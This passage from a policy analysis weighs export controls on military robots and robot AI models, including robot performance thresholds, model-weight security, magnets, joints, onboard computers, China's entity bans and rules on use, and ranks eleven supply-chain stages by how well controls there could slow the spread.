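China's new export thresholds for robots are based on what a machine can physically do, such as climb a 30-centimetre obstacle, which an inspector can measure. A threshold based on the number of training operations depends instead on how a model was made, and the developer holds those records. Two models with the same total can have very different abilities, and a small model with the right training may be more useful to an army than a large one. An order naming a model can respond to a specific danger, as the June order was meant to, but other developers then cannot know what would bring them a similar order.

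**Cost of copying.** A hundred Go2s cost about $160,000 at the lowest price, and a force has to buy replacements for any it loses. A three-billion-parameter AI model takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it downloads in about eight minutes over a 100-megabit connection. It can then be copied at almost no cost.

Customs officers can weigh a crate and compare the robot inside with its paperwork, but they have no comparable way to inspect an encrypted file transfer. A control on model weights therefore has to apply where the developer stores them. Under the Diffusion Rule's guidelines, approved data centres had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to controlled weights. If someone could extract the weights within six months, the centre had to restrict access to a narrow, secured API.

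This method protects large models much better than small ones. To copy a model with a trillion parameters in six months, a thief would have to extract about 127,000 bytes a second. Copying a three-billion-parameter robot model in the same time would take about 380 bytes a second, which would be very hard to notice among ordinary traffic.

**Cutting off a user.** Hosted models are easier to shut off than robots. Anthropic shut off two of its hosted models worldwide within hours, whereas a robot's maker may be able to disable it remotely only if the owner keeps it online. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Robot exporters can be more selective about whom they exclude, since they can refuse one order and fill the next, while Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without excluding Americans too. A model developer that checked its customers' identities in advance could be more selective,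 though a determined army could still use a front company.

A robot maker can avoid a licence by lowering a machine's speed or range, but this may make the machine less useful. A developer could have avoided the Diffusion Rule by publishing a model's weights, which would have spread the model further than any export. Users can avoid a control even more simply, by switching models. In the week of the June order, the Chinese company Moonshot released the AI model Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that such releases weakened the ban, but accepts that they do not prove the models were as capable as Mythos. Robot users can also choose from several downloadable models.

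**Harm to civilian research.** A laboratory that needs an export licence for a large quadruped may wait weeks for the robot but can keep working with the machines it has, whereas a team that relies on a hosted model can lose it in an afternoon. Rozenshtein notes that controlling the weights could even bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restrictions on foreign access also shut out allied governments and AI safety institutes outside the United States. The European Union had just been offered access to Mythos when the order blocked it. The Diffusion Rule would have done much less of this harm because it did not restrict API access or open weights.

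### A modest robot with a better model

An army can also combine a robot and a model, neither of which needs a licence. A Go2 is probably below China's export thresholds, and a downloadable model is outside American controls. An army could buy the robot, mount a small computer on it and add a model that recognises people and vehicles in the camera images. This would make the robot much more useful for scouting, yet the army might not need a licence for any step unless it hired an American engineer.

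Controls on hardware keep some of their value because a better AI model cannot enlarge a robot's battery or strengthen its motors. Even with a better model, the Go2 still cannot carry a heavy load or cross a battlefield on one charge. A better model can help the robot detect more and do more without instructions, which affects how many operators an army needs. For now the improvement is limited, at least for handling objects, because open robot models are still unreliable at unfamiliar tasks.

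A hosted model gives governments slightly more control. If a robot needs a remote server to decide what to do, the provider can close the account. A hosted model is already a poor choice for steering a robot at the front, because the connection may be jammed. But an army could use one beforehand to write navigation code, label thousands of camera images or help design a training program, and then load the results onto the robot. It could also distill the hosted model into a smaller one that runs on board. Closing the account would prevent further help, but the army would keep what it already had.

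End-use controls fit this case better than technical thresholds, but they work only if someone knows what the customer will use the model for. A company that hosts the model may see only requests to label pictures of vehicles, and a company that publishes the model's weights does not deal with the user.

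## Where could controls stop the spread of military robots?

No control at a single stage of the supply chain could stop the spread of military robots. Licensing exports of complete legged robots has the best chance of slowing it, because a few companies make most of them and customs officers can see them. The power to impose this control and most of the others lies with China. Wheeled and tracked vehicles are much harder to control at any stage, since more than 200 companies build them in Ukraine alone and many of their parts are ordinary commercial goods.

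How useful a control would be depends largely on how many suppliers there are, how easily a buyer can replace them, whether officials can see a transfer, what civilians would lose, and which government could act.

A control does not have to be watertight, because armies lose robots quickly. Suppose a force receives r robots a month and loses a fraction d of its fleet each month. The fleet settles at the size where losses equal deliveries:

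N = r / d

Hardware is a better target for controls than software because an army has to keep replacing its robots, but can keep a program once it has copied it. Suppose, for illustration, that a force receives 100 robots a month and loses 20% of its fleet each month. The fleet will level off at 500 robots. If a control halves the deliveries, it will shrink to 250.

### Magnets

The motors in a robot's joints need strong permanent magnets, and China makes 90% of them, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. Japan and the United States make 3% each. A simple measure of concentration adds up the squares of the countries' shares:

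H = Σ s_i²

H is 1 if a single country makes everything. McKinsey's figures give an H of about 0.81 for magnets and 0.27 to 0.30 for precision bearings, position sensors and motor driver boards. These values count the rest of the world as one country.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and some magnets that contain them. These include magnets with dysprosium or terbium, which help a magnet keep its strength in a hot motor. In May, Chinese customs recorded magnet exports about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Exports recovered over the following months as the government issued licences.

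Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained that month that the restrictions had affected production of the company's Optimus humanoid robot, and he had to seek a licence, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk said China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. He did not say how many robots Tesla had failed to build, so the episode is some evidence that licensing can disrupt a robot maker, but it does not show by how much.

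Controlling magnets is also an imprecise way to keep robots from armies. Cars, wind turbines and factory machines use the same magnets, so a strict control would hurt far more civilians than soldiers. Customs officers cannot tell what a crate of magnets will be used for, and may not notice magnets inside a finished motor. An army also needs so few magnets that it can stockpile them. Engineers can sometimes use magnets without the controlled metals if they accept a motor that is larger or must run cooler, but replacing China's production would take years.

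### China's ban on ten American companies

China can also target particular customers. On 22 June 2026 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to ten American companies. *Dueling lists* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, names all ten. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to the American effort to make magnets without China. Red Cat, its subsidiary Teal Drones, Aveox, IMSAR and Jaia Robotics work on drones and other uncrewed systems, including underwater vehicles. The others are Ball Aerospace, L3Harris Maritime Services and Oshkosh Defense, which builds the Marines' ROGUE-Fires missile launcher.

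According to China Daily's *China bans dual-use item sales to 10 US companies* (2026), the ministry said it was protecting national security and countering the "malicious" expansion of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had added Unitree and many other companies to the list two weeks earlier.

The ban forbids people in any country from passing Chinese dual-use items to the ten companies. Exporters can ask the ministry for an exception, as Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. It is unclear how China would enforce the ban abroad.

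The ban covers only goods on China's dual-use list, so the ten companies can still buy many other Chinese parts. Squire Patton Boggs points out that China's system has no broad residual category like the American one, which brings nearly all commercial goods under export rules. Both law firms wrote soon after the ban, too early to measure any lost production. But the choice of targets was shrewd, because the ban hit companies that depend on Chinese supplies and cost China's own exporters almost nothing.

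In August the ministry tightened controls on drone exports to the whole of the United States. Officials now strictly review exports of listed drones, key parts and related technology case by case, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. The measure does not cover ground robots, though some suppliers serve both industries.

### Gears and screws

Japan and Germany have more influence over precision gears and screws. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, which is useful in a humanoid's limbs.

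Gears are a weaker point of control. According to a preview of a market report (Humanoid.guide, 2026), the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has 50% of the market for harmonic drives, which are compact gears for precise joints. Chinese companies already have 42%, and their products cost 30–70% less.

These parts matter most for humanoids and factory arms. The kinds of robot dog that armies have armed use simpler gearing, and tracked vehicles can carry ammunition without precision ball screws. A Japanese and German embargo would therefore mainly affect civilian factories and the least proven military robots. It would also give Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to finish replacing the imports.

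### Integrated joints

A complete integrated joint is a better target for controls than the motor, gearing or sensor inside it. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the drive units that move a robot as its largest cost, with one of the least developed supplier bases. Humanoid.guide estimates that drive units account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts and that China assembles 55% of these units.

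Other manufacturers can enter this market. Chinese companies quickly copied MIT's design, and Unitree makes its own joint motors, as Sun notes. The humanoid maker 1X designs and builds its own motors in California, according to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*.

Making a few joints is much easier, though, than making hundreds of thousands that all work reliably, and an army that loses robots every week needs joints in large numbers. Inspectors can also weigh a joint and measure its torque, so a false declaration about joints is easier to catch than one about magnets. China's new control covers only powerful joints designed for the larger legged robots, so it should have little effect on makers of humanoids and small robot dogs.

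### Batteries and sensors

Controls on batteries would be close to useless. Electric cars and consumer electronics use similar cells in enormous quantities, and some Chinese humanoids already run on batteries developed for cars. Requiring a licence for robot batteries would mostly lead buyers to order batteries sold for other uses.

Supply varies more between types of sensor. China makes 40% of the position sensors, Japan 30% and Germany 15%, so no single government could cut off the supply. Force and touch sensors have fewer suppliers, but a robot doesn't need them to scout or carry supplies. LiDAR scanners and ordinary cameras are common in cars.

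Good thermal cameras and precise navigation units are better candidates for control. They are useful on any military robot, including tracked ones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists already cover some of them. But China does not belong to the arrangement, and a thermal camera bought for a fire brigade works just as well on a military vehicle.

### Onboard computers

The hardware that gives the United States the most leverage is the small computer that processes a robot's camera images and runs its AI models. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are especially popular. According to MERICS, Unitree, UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest version.

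The United States has not focused its export controls on these modules because they are poorly suited to training large models. They have relatively little memory bandwidth and cannot be linked like the chips in a data centre. MERICS suggests that this exemption may not last as the modules become more powerful.

Russia's drones show how hard it would be to enforce a control. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. It contained a Chinese-made minicomputer, the Leetop A203, with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. The United States had restricted exports of electronics to Russia since 2022. At least some modules therefore reached Russia despite the restrictions, but the find doesn't show how many, or how much more Russia had to pay for them.

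Such leaks are unsurprising. In December 2024 NVIDIA cut the price of a Jetson starter kit to $249, and the module fits in a pocket. Distributors sell it to universities, hobbyists and factories, often already built into another company's computer. Governments can pursue the intermediaries, but new trading companies are easy to set up. In 2026 Britain named two Chinese companies in sanctions on Russian drone production, according to an earlier issue of the Shenzhen bulletin.

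Losing access to Jetson would slow some military projects without stopping the robots. A walking policy needs little computing power, and a remotely driven vehicle needs even less. The loss would most affect robots that have to recognise objects or run a large model on board. Their makers could use weaker chips or switch to Chinese ones, but they would have to rewrite software.

### Complete robots

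Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Reports that Chinese companies made 97% of the 16,500 humanoids shipped in the third quarter seem to combine the first-half share with the third-quarter count.

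Even the totals for that half-year are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two research firms counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 shipments worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Another research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) puts China's share of IDC's total at 95%, but TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9%.

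The higher figure may count robots made by Chinese companies and the lower one robots delivered in China. If so, Chinese makers sent roughly 4,000 humanoids abroad in six months. China dominates the market by any of these figures, and ChinaTechNews reports that AgiBot and Unitree control about three quarters of it.

Quadrupeds matter more to armies now than humanoids do. Unitree had over 60% of the quadruped market by unit sales by 2023, according to Sun. Buyers can turn to Ghost Robotics or Boston Dynamics instead, but they will pay many times more and face American export rules. Shipments are also easy to see, and civilian customers can usually wait for a licence. These are the main reasons to control exports of quadrupeds.

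China's new licensing rules test this approach. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the Associated Press that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries. The rules won't affect the PLA, which buys domestically, and they probably don't cover the cheap Go2.

Order size could be a useful extra trigger for controls. An order for 500 Go2s from a trading company with no obvious use for them should cause alarm, unlike a university laboratory's order for one. The Chinese thresholds are based on each robot's performance, not the number ordered. An army could split its order among resellers, so manufacturers would also need to record serial numbers and require resellers to report large sales.

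### Training data and computing power

Robot foundation models learn partly from recordings of teleoperated robots. According to Sun, the American company Scale AI estimates that China controls about 90% of the market for robot training data. Scale AI has an interest in this comparison because it sells training data. Controls on the recordings would be weak because anyone can copy the files, and NVIDIA has had good results training on video from cameras worn by people. An army also needs recordings of its own tasks, which it can make itself.

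A government can more easily control who owns the company that collects the data. In October 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss-Swedish maker of factory robots, for $5.375 billion. SoftBank's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025) says the purchase needed approval in China, among other places. On 4 November 2026 SoftBank received notice that China had prohibited the part of the deal that covered ABB's robotics business in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026).

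China's order against ABB's deal with SoftBank leaves the future of the worldwide deal unclear. China issued it out of concern that data could leave the country, according to Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026). The order concerns a civilian industry, and the reporting does not connect the deal to military robots, but it shows that China can act on concerns about robot data without inspecting any files.

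Limiting computing power for training would be even less effective, since a gaming graphics card is enough to train a robot to walk. A limit low enough to stop a military laboratory from adapting a robot foundation model would also affect universities, film studios and video game players.

### Updates, spare parts and repair

A manufacturer keeps some influence over a robot after selling it, since it can refuse to send updates, repair a broken leg or supply a new joint. This influence grows with use, because robots often break down in mud and under fire.

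Restricting spare parts would be a more effective control than withholding software updates. An army can keep its robots offline and run old software for years, but it needs physical parts to repair a broken joint. Withholding security updates would also leave civilian owners of the same model exposed to hackers, unless the maker could cut off military users alone.

Requests for parts could also expose diversion. If a university buys ten robots and a repair shop near a front line later requests parts for the same serial numbers, the maker has good reason to investigate. An army can avoid such requests by stripping damaged robots for parts or buying extra ones at the start, but both cost money and reduce the number of robots it can put into service.

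### The engineers who put it together

The students in Chongqing showed that fixing a rifle to a robot dog takes little skill. Building a fleet that keeps working despite mud, jamming and constant losses takes far more, and few engineers have done it. American rules on defense services already cover some of the work these engineers do for foreign armies.

Since 15 September 2026 China has had a harsher tool, a regulation that lets authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that might endanger industrial or technological security. The Shenzhen bulletin notes that the regulation sets no time limit for these exit bans and does not require any harm to have occurred. Officials must normally give reasons in writing, and the person can appeal. The bulletin advises companies to obtain a technology licence before they send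 engineers abroad to train customers.

Such controls could deter a company from sending a team to a foreign army, but they are much less likely to catch an engineer who gives advice in a private video call. A vague rule may also seriously harm civilian research by keeping researchers away from ordinary conferences and joint projects. The supply of engineers is also growing, since universities around the world teach ROS.

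### Ranking the stages

The ranking below is a judgement of how far each control could slow foreign armies' use of legged robots without placing an unacceptable burden on civilians.

| Rank | Stage | Few suppliers? | Hard to replace? | Can officials see a transfer? | Civilian loss | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete legged robots | Yes | Moderately | Usually | Moderate | China |
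| 2 | Integrated joints | At large scale | Moderately | Often | Moderate | China |
| 3 | Updates, parts and repair | Yes, for each model | Moderately | Sometimes | Moderate | The maker's government |
| 4 | Engineers | No | For complex work | Rarely | High if rules are vague | United States, China |
| 5 | Magnets | Very few | Yes, for years | Only before assembly | Very high | China |
| 6 | Onboard computers | Yes, at the top end | Moderately | Rarely | High | United States |
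| 7 | Sensors | Some types | Some types | Rarely | Moderate to high | Several countries |
| 8 | Gears and screws | Yes, for ball screws | Less each year | Sometimes | High | Japan, Germany, China |
| 9 | Training data | Disputed | No | Rarely | Moderate | China, United States |
| 10 | Batteries | No | No | Yes, but not their use | Very high | China |
| 11 | Training computing power | At the top end | No, for small policies | Rarely | High | United States |

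A very bad answer to one question can outweigh good answers to the others. Magnets have by far the most concentrated supply, but they rank fifth because a strict control would hurt so many civilians. They would rank first for a government that only wanted to damage a rival's robot production.

The order also depends on who is acting. Western governments can do little about the export of Chinese robots and joints. Their best options are licensing their own manufacturers, controlling engineering help and watching bulk sales of onboard computers. For tracked vehicles, the first two rows barely apply. Thermal cameras, navigation units and engineers would rank higher, but controlling all three would still do little to slow the spread, because a soldier can drive such a vehicle with an ordinary camera and a radio.

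### Control the parts or the customers?

One argument for component controls is that they don't depend on identifying the final customer. A shortage of magnets or joints also slows production of robots that no government has yet put on a control list. China's licensing of magnet exports showed that such controls can work quickly.

The main problem is that such controls encourage the buyer to develop substitutes. A manufacturer has reason to switch to a domestic part when

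c_dom < c_for + pL

where c_dom and c_for are the prices of the domestic and foreign parts, p is the chance of losing the foreign supply, and L is the cost of that loss. Suppose a foreign joint costs $500 and a lost delivery would cost the manufacturer $2,000 for each joint. With a 5% chance of a cut-off, a domestic joint is worth buying at up to $600. If a new control raises the chance to 30%, the figure becomes $1,100. A threat can therefore create a market for the substitute even if the government never carries it out.

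Each use of component controls makes the next one weaker, because the target looks for replacements. The Pentagon responded to China's dominance in magnets by buying a stake in MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteeing a minimum price for some of its output. MERICS expects that Chinese companies may likewise find replacements for the Western and Japanese parts they still import. Governments therefore have a reason to save component controls for an emergency.

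End-user controls do less harm to civilian customers because they block sales only to an army or arms maker. They can also vary in strictness. In February 2026 China put 40 Japanese organisations on two lists, according to the law firm Han Kun. Dual-use exports to the 20 on the first list are banned. The other 20 are on a watch list, which lets trade continue but requires a risk assessment and assurances about use for each licence.

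Sun objects that the Chinese system produces new military suppliers faster than they can be added to any list. This is a strong argument against relying on lists of Chinese companies, but a weaker one against checks on large orders, which apply even to unlisted buyers.

End-user controls also provoke retaliation. On 23 July 2026 the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war. China restricted 14 European organisations the next day, and its commerce ministry cited the sanctions as a reason (MOFCOM, 2026). In April, China had already added seven European organisations to its export control list, including the gun maker FN Herstal and the sensor maker HENSOLDT, according to Thomson Reuters' *China includes seven EU entities in export control list* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs warns that each measured response makes the next one easier.

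### Build more, or regulate use?

Rush Doshi, a former China director at the US National Security Council, has called for larger-scale manufacturing among American allies. Sun supports the idea and suggests procurement rules that would reward companies for making equipment allied forces can use together. An alternative to Unitree would protect allied armies if China cut off supplies, and would give smaller states another supplier. It would also give the governments involved a say over exports, which they don't have now.

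Such a programme would be slow and expensive. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in a year, ten times the American figure, according to data Doshi cited to Congress. MERICS reports that companies such as Unitree can sell robots for less than half the price international competitors charge. Humanoid.guide's *US Lawmakers Target Humanoid Robot Supply Chains* describes several American bills on the subject, but legislation alone would not create manufacturing capacity.

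A deeper objection is that allied production makes armies less dependent on China but does nothing to slow the spread of military robots, and would probably speed it up by adding suppliers and lowering prices. It is a sensible policy for a government worried about falling behind, but it would not limit the number of armed robots in the world.

The last position is to accept that the robots will spread, and to regulate what armies do with them. The best argument for it is that the other three positions are weak. Governments cannot recall public software, and an army can build a tracked vehicle from parts that no control list will ever cover. Rules could require a person to authorise each use of force, set tests that a weapon must pass before an army fields it, and make commanders keep records that investigators can examine.

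Armed groups would ignore such rules, and governments may abandon them when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines over the winter of 2025–26. Compliance would be harder to check with robots than with mines, because a software update can turn a remotely driven vehicle into one that selects its own targets without changing its appearance. Unlike export controls, however, rules on use can apply to robots that an army already owns or builds at home.
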